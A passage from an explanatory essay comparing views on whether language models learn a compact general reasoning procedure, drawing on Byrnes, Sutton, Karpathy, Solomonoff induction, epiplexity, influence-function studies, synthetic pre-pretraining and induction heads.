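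### What each version predicts

The claim that a model has no access to meaning is based on the kind of data it trained on, so nothing the model wrote could refute it. The claim that a model only stitches together text it has seen is easier to test, because such a model should fail whenever the corpus contains neither the problem nor anything like its solution. Researchers can check this for models such as Olmo 3, whose training data are public.

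If models fetch stored programs, as Chollet described in 2024, then changing the names and numbers in a familiar problem should reduce their accuracy only slightly, but they should fail at problems that need a new sequence of steps. This prediction can be tested only if somebody decides beforehand which programs the training could have supplied. Otherwise, a sceptic can explain any success by saying that the model must have already stored the program. Researchers can also look for stored programs inside the network, and they have already found collections of rules of thumb in models that do arithmetic.

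The two views also differ on what happens when a model is improved or damaged. If one compact procedure does the reasoning, improving it should help in many unrelated fields at once, and damaging it should hurt performance in all of them. If ability is a collection of patterns, improving or damaging some of them should mostly affect the skills that rely on them. Real results may well fall in between, since even separate skills can share parts.

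If Feldman is right, small models will lose rare cases first. Karpathy expects that too, so a small model that is bad at trivia is no evidence for either side. A clearer test, based on Goedecke's objection, would be to remove memorised material from a model and then put the relevant facts in its prompt. Its reasoning should recover if the core view is right, but stay impaired if reasoning depends on the memorised examples themselves.

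## The view that the simple algorithm belongs to the learner, not the text

The core view and the many-patterns view are both about what training leaves inside a language model. On the learner view, a simple, general learning method exists, but it is part of whatever does the learning, such as a brain. Text records some of what the method has produced but doesn't contain the method. Most people who hold this view think language models lack the method, though some think engineers have already written it as the training program.

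### Byrnes and the cortex

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. People also get much better at operating a new remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone assembling a dataset first.

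Byrnes thinks the power of language models comes almost entirely from imitating human text. He contrasts them with children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language and create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He says a model trained on text without grammar would never start producing grammar. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* cited a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents developed signals with recognisable meanings. But those agents learned by trying to achieve goals together in a shared environment, not by copying text, so the experiment fits Byrnes's view quite well.

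He also guesses that an AI with the brain's algorithm could learn from scratch on about one gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. No existing system comes close to this. He says that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict each other, and that none has led to a useful simulation. The cortex therefore proves that a learner with human abilities is possible, but not that it is simple. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful, but conceded that one of them could account for most of the benefit.

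Byrnes returned to the difference between a learner and its products in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He says that if engineers wrote a working program that gathers new data and keeps retraining a language model on it, the ability to keep learning would come from that program and not from imitation. In-context learning matters so much to the core view because it needs no such program.

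### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton helped invent reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward it receives. His main objection to language models in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with him and his former student, is that their weights never change once they are in use. He thinks any mind has to keep learning, since the world is vastly more complex than the mind, partly because it contains other minds. In his view, an agent can only have rough approximations of the world and has to revise them when it meets a new part of it.

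Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Human experts would have to work out what training data it needed before developers could generate that data artificially. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need the experts to do this. Sutton makes a similar point about speech. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say it.

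Sutton doesn't claim that the right learner is trivial. If engineers simply update a network after every new example, it loses much of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. He proposes giving each weight its own learned rate of change, so that a new example alters only a few weights. The system would also keep adding units with random weights and testing which are useful. He says that forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, and he says he has discussed investment with his interviewers, who work for a venture capital firm, which is a reason to treat the claim as a forecast for now.

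AlphaZero, a 2017 system from Google DeepMind, is better evidence. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) recounts how a single algorithm learned to beat specialised programs at several games without any human games to imitate. This shows that a general learner can reach superhuman ability without a corpus. But the rules of a board game let a program work out exactly what each move will do. Sutton himself says that the field can't yet build systems that learn how the world works and then plan with what they have learned.

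After interviewing Sutton in 2025, Patel objected on the Dwarkesh Podcast that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL" (reinforcement learning), in which choosing the next token is an action and the reward arrives immediately. If he is right, pretraining and learning from experience differ only in degree, and a model can start with pretraining and then continue learning from experience. Sutton isn't opposed to that in principle, as he says prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". They still disagree about whether text can supply the ability to learn or only a head start.

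### What fits in a genome

Byrnes also argues that the brain's algorithm has to be simple enough to fit into the human genome. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits to record:

3,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 6,000,000,000 bits = 750 megabytes

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. That is the most evolution can specify through DNA, and it has to cover the whole body. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes, from his discussion with Karpathy, counts one byte per letter.) Recording even one bit about each of a brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, some 17,000 times the genome's capacity, so genes can't list the connections one by one. In Patel's words, evolution gives us "the algorithm to find the knowledge". An adult's vocabulary and memory of the local streets must come from learning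 during life.

The size of the genome does not show that Karpathy's billion-parameter core is feasible, even though the core, at two gigabytes, would be nearly three times as large. Parameters hold the results of learning, while the genome holds instructions for building a learner. A closer counterpart to the genome is a training program such as nanochat, whose 8,000 lines take up a few hundred kilobytes, not counting the software libraries they rely on. The genome puts no limit on how much a brain needs to store once it has learned to reason.

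Karpathy stresses how much evolution builds into animals. When Patel suggested that an AI, like an animal, should make sense of the world from scratch, Karpathy replied that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, so it can't have learned to run by trial and error. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. When Patel then brought up the size of the genome, Karpathy agreed that DNA must encode some algorithms for learning during life.

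The zebra's built-in behaviour can fit within the 750 megabytes because that figure limits the information in the genome, not the amount of behaviour it can produce. One line of Python prints an addition table with 12,769 entries, and a short rule for growing nerve cells could lay down millions of connections in a regular pattern. The genome argument therefore works for details that no short rule would produce, such as the words of French. It doesn't show that animals learn to run, or that most of what an adult can do is learned.

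It also doesn't show that the learner is simple. The genome's 750 megabytes could hold 7,500 separate procedures of 100 kilobytes each. The brain's share must be smaller, because the same DNA also builds the liver and the skeleton, and probably much of it does nothing. But DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, and one of Byrnes's readers suggested that parts of the algorithm may lie outside the genes. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the cell is the computer that runs the program, and the 750 megabytes don't include whatever the cell contributes.

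The analogy with evolution can even support the core view. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which a system can learn more. Patel suggested that pretraining, like evolution, may find a learning algorithm, which would then be in the model's weights. Evolution found one without text, but that doesn't prove text can't serve the same purpose.

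### A universal learner that nobody can run

There is a mathematical proof that a completely general learner can be short to write down. Ray Solomonoff, another of the three people who discovered Kolmogorov complexity, devised it in the 1960s. His method, Solomonoff induction, starts with every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. A program of length |p| bits gets a weight of 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner throws out every program whose output conflicts with the data so far and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the rest. In symbols,

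M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the learner gives the next symbol, b, a probability of M(xb)/M(x), apart from a technical correction for programs that stop producing output.

Suppose a program of K bits produces the data. The learner never discards this program, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K). The learner's total penalty, measured in bits as in pretraining, therefore can't exceed K, however long the data go on. A 464-bit program produces the addition table, so on a computer that runs Python, a learner that knew no arithmetic would lose at most about 464 bits over the whole table. Guessing blindly at 68 of the 12,769 entries would incur as large a penalty. The same learner, defined in a few lines of mathematics, would also learn grammar or the orbits of the planets.

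Nobody can run this learner. Some programs go on forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Setting a time limit solves that problem but leaves far too many candidates, since there are more than 10^139 different strings of 464 bits. A practical learner needs shortcuts, and the proof doesn't tell us whether the best shortcuts are simple or whether one set of them would do for every subject. (Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction on a small scale.)

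Even this ideal learner, though tiny, would need a lot of data to know much, because for human text K includes every fact that can't be worked out from the others.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The many-patterns view draws on theorems that seem to rule out a universal learner. Suppose, for example, that a doctor diagnoses a disease from three yes-or-no symptoms. There are eight combinations of symptoms, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which combinations indicate the disease. After the doctor sees the right answer for six combinations, four rules still fit. For each of the two remaining combinations, two of these rules give "yes" and two give "no". If all 256 rules are equally likely, any way of guessing the remaining answers, including Solomonoff induction, is right half the time.

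But nearly all possible rules are patternless when there are many cases. With 1,000 yes-or-no answers instead of eight, fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the possible lists can be compressed by more than 100 bits. An average over all lists is therefore effectively an average over noise, but a doctor's cases have patterns.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) developed this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*. They argue that real problems tend to produce data with short descriptions, and that neural networks favour such data too. They found that networks designed for images could compress datasets from unrelated fields, and that language models tended to generate simple sequences even when their parameters were random. This helps with a gap in Gwern's argument. The usual training objective doesn't penalise bulky solutions,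 but some preference for simple ones may come from the network's design, before it has seen any text.

The theorems therefore don't refute the learner view, but they show that every successful learner must favour some problems over others. A preference for simplicity may not be enough. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the news site Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, but "better at learning the things that are relevant in the human world". Babies, for example, prefer to look at face-like patterns within minutes of birth. If the brain depends on many such preferences, its learning algorithm is less simple than Byrnes believes.

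### Whether engineers have already found it

Some of Byrnes's critics agree that a simple learning algorithm exists but think language models already use it. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each token, a transformer computes how much to draw on each earlier token. Training adjusts the transformer's parameters by a method called gradient descent. One critic, commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, thought a 30-page guide could convey the simple core of modern language models, and that the brain looked far more complicated. Karpathy told Patel that the transformer reminded him of a piece of cortex, because it can learn from text, audio or video.

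The main evidence for this position is that several rival designs, including Mamba, xLSTM and RWKV, match the transformer but don't clearly beat it. One of Byrnes's readers concluded that most progress comes from scale, meaning more data and computing power, and that people dismiss the existing algorithm because they expect the secret of intelligence to look different. Another reader replied that the rivals may share a limit because they share an overall approach. This objection seems fair because changing the network while still training it to predict the same kind of text tests only part of the learner.

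Byrnes answers that learning algorithms can differ greatly in how much performance they get from the same computing power. He cites a 2020 comparison in which transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, followed different performance curves as computing power grew. A brain-like algorithm could follow a third curve. One reader, who had modelled other parts of the brain, thought that the cortex and the transformer do the same type of thing, so AI mainly lacks a counterpart to those other parts. When another critic raised the possibility of adding brain components to language models, Byrnes replied that AI researchers already know what the parts outside the cortex contribute, such as learning from reward. He thinks they are missing the cortex's algorithm.

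Research on training efficiency partly supports each side. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the same group, attributes most of the improvement to innovations whose benefit grows with computing power. That suggests that today's algorithm is more than a collection of small tricks, which supports Byrnes's critics. But it also means that two designs can perform equally well in small models and then diverge in large ones, so a tie between the transformer and its rivals is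 weaker evidence than it seems.

Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would never be able to found and run a large company unaided, and he expected this to become clear quite soon. In 2026, the publication Transformer reported little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working. That counts against his confidence, but it is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because a clumsy learner might also get very far with enough text. Even if the transformer is the simple algorithm, it would learn nothing useful from random characters, so something in the data must still explain the result.

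### Where the three views part

People on all sides can accept that the training program is short and that large models store a great many facts. They disagree about six things:

1. What in the data matters. If the core view is right, it should be the traces of reasoning in the text, and on the many-patterns view it should be how many kinds of case the text covers. A strong general learner could make do with any data that has enough structure, and Sutton would prefer experience to text.
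2. Whether models acquire a learning procedure. The core view requires one that works inside the trained model, without further changes to the weights. Chollet's 2024 account was that models mostly fetch what they have stored, and Sutton doesn't count a system with frozen weights as a learner.
3. Whether there is one procedure or many. A short training program could produce either, so this depends on what is inside the trained network.
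4. Whether ability reaches beyond the corpus. A general procedure should work on unfamiliar problems, whereas a collection of patterns should fail where the patterns run out. Byrnes expects imitation to hit a ceiling at existing human knowledge.
5. Whether ability separates from knowledge. Karpathy's plan requires this. The learner view requires it only of the learner before training, which has no knowledge to remove.
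6. How small a capable model can be. Karpathy hopes for a billion parameters, while Gwern has proposed making models very large. A short learning algorithm is compatible with both, and Sutton and Javed want theirs to run in a mind with a trillion parameters.

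## What in the training data produces general ability

According to the core view, models get their general ability from the reasoning people put into their writing. But if a network could get much of the same ability from chess games or computer-generated patterns, human text would be just one convenient source of structure, and there would be less reason to look for a procedure hidden in it.

### Measuring structure

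Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can get out of a dataset. Let X be a dataset, treated as a random draw from some source, and let T be a limit on computing steps. Consider every program that can, within T steps, generate data of this kind and also calculate the probability of any given dataset. P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

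where |P| is the program's length in bits and E means the average over the datasets the source might produce. This is the two-part code with a time limit, and each part gets its own name:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure worth learning, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to a learner with that much computing power.

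The time limit makes a big difference. Encryption software can stretch a short secret key into a billion digits. A short program containing the key can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But if modern cryptography is sound, nobody without the key can predict the digits in a reasonable time. For any practical learner, then, the information in the digits is nearly all entropy and almost no epiplexity.

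Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the candidates. Counting the bits in a network's weights would overstate what it had learned, so they estimate this from the training run instead. At each step, the network assigns a probability to the next piece of data before training on it. They add up

log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)

over the whole run, where Z_i is the data at step i, P_i is the network at that step and P_M is the finished network. On a graph of the loss (the penalty per token), this is the area under the curve and above the final loss. Suppose the loss averages 4.1 bits per token over a billion tokens and ends at 4.0. The area is then 100 million bits, so the network has absorbed about 12.5 megabytes of structure, while some 500 megabytes of randomness remain. If the data are random digits, the loss never falls. If they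 are "010101" repeated, it falls at once. The area is small in both cases.

This estimate isn't rigorous. A slower, more careful method typically gives a figure several times smaller. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, though, so the rankings are more reliable than the amounts.

Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small pictures, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity and pictures the least. The pictures had the most total information, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail such as the exact colour of each pixel. A rougher calculation, for a trillion tokens and about as much computing power as Meta used to train Llama 3, also put text ahead of images and video. This fits what AI developers have found in practice, which is that pretraining on text helps even with tasks as different as controlling robots, while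 pretraining on images helps with fewer tasks.

This result does not clearly favour the core view. A high value means the best practical description of text is long, but the total doesn't separate reasoning from facts.

### Structure that nobody put there

The one-line program for the addition table contains all the structure in the table. But for a learner with limited computing power, data can have much more structure than the program that produced them. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. The researchers trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the networks learned almost immediately. Rule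 30 is so chaotic that the loss never fell. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and the networks learned a lot of structure.

Conway's Game of Life, a similar system on a two-dimensional grid, has examples of this structure. Its simple rule produces gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid, and other shapes that blink or stay still. A computer with enough time can predict the grid by applying the rule repeatedly, without the concept of a glider. A learner without enough time for this will predict better if it has learned the shapes, their speeds and what happens when they collide. Describing all of that takes more bits than the rule itself. Similarly, the rules of chess and AlphaZero's training algorithm are both short, but the strategy it learned from them takes up megabytes of weights.

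What a dataset "contains" therefore depends on who is learning from it. A dataset can even contain methods that its producer never used. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, where predicting the culprit's name requires working it out from the clues, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues.

In a simple test by Finzi and colleagues, a program made up a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, revealed part of the table, and then printed a sequence of 512 symbols drawn from it. Networks trained on this output learned to use the revealed part and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far. Estimating the hidden part is a small learning procedure that the program itself doesn't use, so this is good evidence that prediction can create learning procedures. But Finzi and colleagues think there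 is probably no single efficient strategy for inferences of this sort, so a network may need a different one for each kind of data.

One of their experiments shows a short program replacing a collection of patterns. Some networks had to predict the result of many steps of rule 54 directly, while others could write out the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and they absorbed more patterns as computing power grew. Beyond a certain point, the networks that wrote out the rows suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. A learner may therefore rely on many patterns only because it lacks the computing power to run the short program. With natural data, however, Finzi and colleagues expect more computing power to uncover more structure, since the short program might have to simulate the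 physical world.

More structure can also help with new tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, giving the moves and then the final position, or the position first and then the moves. The second order is harder, because the network has to work out how the game reached that position, and data in that order had higher epiplexity. Both kinds of network did equally well on chess puzzles after further training on them, but the ones that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The puzzle result fits the researchers' warning that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, since the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to it.

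### Tracing answers to documents

Epiplexity describes a dataset as a whole. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines which documents matter for reasoning in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 easy school maths problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

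The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it from the corpus, retrain the model and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. ∇L(x, θ) describes how training on document x changes them, and ∇f(θ) describes how the log-probability of the answer responds when they change. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which determine how far a document can move the parameters before the rest of the corpus counteracts it. A score of 1 means the document raises the answer's log-probability by 1. Ruis and colleagues had to approximate H, and they scored a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. As a check, they repeated a smaller round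 of training with high-scoring documents removed. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The answers to individual steps were often in the sample, but in documents that ranked lower. Many of the influential documents showed how to do the calculation. For the slope problems, they included a JavaScript function for the equation of a line and an exam question about the slope formula. Documents that explained or programmed the method were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

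A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with slope problems that used other numbers, whereas the factual questions mostly relied on separate sets of documents. That is hard to explain if a model only stitches together text it has seen. But it doesn't support a single general procedure either, because the scores for different kinds of mathematics problem mostly didn't correlate. This is what one would expect if the corpus contained thousands of separate procedures. The best sign of something shared is that code had a strong influence on all the kinds of problem. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, supplied ten times as many of the top documents as its share of the corpus would predict. (Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the right answers less probable.)

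The main weakness, as Ruis and colleagues acknowledge, is that they scored only a sample of the training documents. The models might rely on rare documents that contain the answers but weren't in the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, which seems right.

Influence functions are also open to doubt. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites earlier findings that their scores mostly follow the surface form of a text and are poor at recovering facts. Ruis and colleagues partly checked for this with questions that looked like their mathematics problems but needed no reasoning, and the correlations mostly disappeared. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites other tracing research that also found memorisation for knowledge and generalisation for reasoning. It adds that influential documents often support a factual answer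 without stating it. An answer's absence from those documents is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, and the correlations between problems matter more.

*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compared facts and procedures by adding notes to the prompt. Some notes gave definitions, formulas and theorems, and others gave solution plans and ways of checking the result. Both kinds helped, but the plans generally helped more. This is slight evidence against Karpathy's cognitive core, which would keep the procedures and look up the facts. The models still had all their stored facts, though, so they may have needed extra facts less.

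### Training on data without human content

If text is useful because of the procedures it contains, a network might learn some of them from data without words. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Procedural Pretraining* because ordinary text entangles knowledge with reasoning, which is much the same reason Karpathy wants to rewrite the corpus. In the usual experiment, a network trains briefly on generated data before it trains on text.

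Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later on. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), Hu and Petty's largest experiment used a model with a billion parameters and 1.6 billion tokens of text, and the brackets lowered the model's perplexity by about 2%. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, so lower is better. A later replication in English and five other European languages, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), reproduced the gain under the original conditions, but not consistently with other languages or model sizes.

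Brackets have only one kind of structure, which people chose. Solomonoff induction suggests a more general source of training data, the outputs of all possible programs. Suppose a computer writes programs by picking instructions at random, and a network has to predict their output. The network's average loss is lowest if it predicts by Solomonoff's weighted vote, apart from a limit on running time. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on such data in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Bloem passes random noise through randomly chosen computations, which makes it better training data. Bloem shows that in carefully controlled conditions, repeating the process enriches the data further.

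The most ambitious version so far is *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026). One network writes programs in a minimal programming language, and a second network learns to predict their output. The first is rewarded for programs that extend what the second has recently been learning. Neither network trains on natural data, although the researchers did use some text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. As the researchers used more computing power, the second network got steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech and melodies. It improved much more slowly when they used randomly chosen programs instead. A universal source of programs is therefore not enough without a way to select the useful ones.

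Loss fell with computing power at rates similar to those of networks trained directly on natural data, though a similar rate doesn't mean a similarly low loss. A network that has never read English can learn to expect a word that keeps recurring in a document, but it can't know that ice cream melts. Cowsik and colleagues hope to capture structure such as copying and recursion rather than the "contingent information" in any one dataset, which still has to come from text.

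### How much generated data adds

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported some of the largest gains. The training sequences came from a 12 × 12 grid with ten possible states per cell and a small random neural network as the update rule. Each sequence had its own rule, so memorising earlier sequences helped little, and the model had to infer the rule from the sequence itself. After 164 million tokens of this, the model trained on text, mathematics or code as usual. Its final perplexity was 4–6% lower in most comparisons, and it reached the ordinary model's final result up to 1.6 times faster. The share of school mathematics problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Its score on a varied set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

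A 6% drop in perplexity saves log₂(1/0.94), or about 0.09 bits per token. A network that starts by guessing among 50,000 tokens and reduces its perplexity to 15 saves log₂(50,000/15), or 11.7 bits. On these figures, text accounts for over 99% of the improvement in prediction. If Gwern is right that reasoning lies in the last small fractions of a bit, the generated data could matter more than this suggests. But the gain on school mathematics was also small.

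Lee and colleagues also tested which parts of the network the benefit depended on. Resetting the attention layers, which let a transformer draw on earlier tokens, hurt performance most. Ruis and colleagues left those layers out of their influence scores, so they may have missed some of what different kinds of reasoning share. The most useful automata, however, differed by subject. Text benefited most from complex patterns and code from somewhat simpler ones. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that particular kinds of generated data improved particular abilities. If generated data taught one general procedure, the choice of data should matter less.

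Stern and colleagues then found that much of the gain could come from a weak baseline. They repeated one of the experiments with automata and got an improvement of 5.4%. But changing only the scale of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared. They also ran tests with fixed total computing power, so that time spent on generated data meant less time for text. Models trained on text alone always predicted new text at least as well, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them.

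Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of text, and training briefly on brackets first usually raised average benchmark scores by a point or two. Training first on ordinary text for the same length of time had little effect. The benefit came with better recall of words from much earlier in a passage rather than better grammar, and it collapsed when the main corpus contained no web text. But they didn't vary the starting numbers as Stern and colleagues had, so part of their gain may also come from a weak comparison.

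Stern and colleagues also found that models began to forget what they had learned from generated data as soon as training on text began. Mixing the two throughout training prevented this but didn't clearly improve the models' predictions of text. Generated data did help when added to only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a person might learn from, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. The most likely explanation is that models learn a few useful operations from brackets and automata, such as keeping track of earlier symbols, which they would learn from a large text corpus anyway.

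## Whether models acquire a learning procedure from data

Keeping track of earlier symbols helps a model predict text, but the core view is correct only if models have a full learning procedure. In-context learning is the most direct evidence that they do. If a model learns anything from the examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, the method for learning must already be in the weights.

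A more modest explanation is that the model uses the examples only to identify the task. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model may recognise the task as translation and use the French it learned in pretraining. With an invented language, it would have to learn from the examples themselves. Researchers have mostly studied this distinction in small transformers, because they can control everything a small model trains on and trace how it reaches its answers.

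### Induction heads

The simplest learning procedure that researchers have found in language models continues a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions the Dursley family several times. The paper's models process "Dursleys" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys".

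Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and copies the values of those that match best. Two heads in different layers can complete the name:

1. In the earlier layer, one head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The token "leys" now carries the information that it came after "urs".
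2. Further on in the text, the model reaches "urs" again and has to predict what comes next.
3. In the later layer, the other head, called the induction head, compares "urs" with these records and finds the match at "leys".
4. The induction head copies "leys" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it.

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because the key for "leys" has to include information about the previous token, which only an earlier layer can add.

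The rule is that if B came after A earlier in the text, B will probably come after A again. It works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training, so a stored table of common word pairs couldn't replace it. That makes it a real learning procedure that needs only one example, though it is very limited because it can only copy.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a passage is to predict than the 50th. Early in training, the advantage was less than 0.22 bits. After the models had read roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, it had jumped to about 0.58 bits, where it stayed. The final value was similar for models of many sizes. Induction heads formed during the same short period as the jump. The models also began to make mistakes one would expect from induction heads, such as becoming worse at predicting "Mrs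 Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the network's design so that each key included some information about the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models got much better at using context, which they otherwise never did, and larger models improved earlier in training. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. This is strong evidence for small models, but the researchers didn't remove heads from their largest ones. They also point out that models may learn to combine layers at this stage, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

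Later work suggests that mechanisms other than induction heads matter more when a large model learns a task from a few examples. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison across several language models in which this ability depended mainly on heads that carry a compact representation of the task. Induction heads may be a step towards these heads during training. Remembering names also counts for a lot in a measure based on the 500th token, and while that is useful in a novel, it isn't the kind of learning the core view is about.

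### Gradient descent inside the prompt

Fitting a line to data is a better test than copying, because the right answer usually isn't in the prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), each prompt lists inputs and outputs of a randomly chosen linear function and ends with a new input, whose output the transformer has to predict. Every prompt uses a different function, so remembering earlier ones is little help. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, describe this kind of training as a way of "learning a learning algorithm" from data. According to Rød and colleagues, Garg and colleagues' small transformers performed about as well as methods designed for such functions, and they could also learn decision trees and small neural networks from examples.

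One way for a transformer to do this is to carry out gradient descent, the method that developers use to train the transformer itself. Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict the output for 3. A learner that assumes the rule is *y* = *wx* could start with *w* = 0 and measure its error as

½ [ (w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)² ]

At *w* = 0 the slope of this error is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. Gradient descent moves *w* against the slope. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. Written out in full, the prediction is

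0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6

An attention head can compute the same sum without calculating *w*. The keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the outputs 2 and 4, and the query is 3. The head multiplies each key by the query and by the matching value, then adds the results. Its weights supply the 0.2. This works exactly for linear attention, which leaves out a step called softmax. In ordinary attention, softmax turns the products of keys and queries into positive shares that add up to one.

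Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that the same construction works with any number of inputs and outputs. To see whether training would find this solution, they trained a single layer of linear attention on random functions with ten inputs, giving it ten examples of each function. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent with the best step size. Its weights also matched those in the construction, apart from a difference in scale. A layer using the average of the two sets of weights worked just as well.

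The trained layer also failed in the same cases as gradient descent. A step size of 0.2 gives the correct weight of 2 for the inputs 1 and 2, but with the examples (3, 6) and (4, 8), it gives 0.2 × (6 × 3 + 8 × 4) = 10. When von Oswald and colleagues tested both methods on larger inputs than in training, their errors grew quickly and by the same amount. This is good evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent, but it also shows that the layer had learned a less general version than the textbook algorithm. Training had fixed the step size to suit the training tasks, whereas a person using gradient descent could choose a new one.

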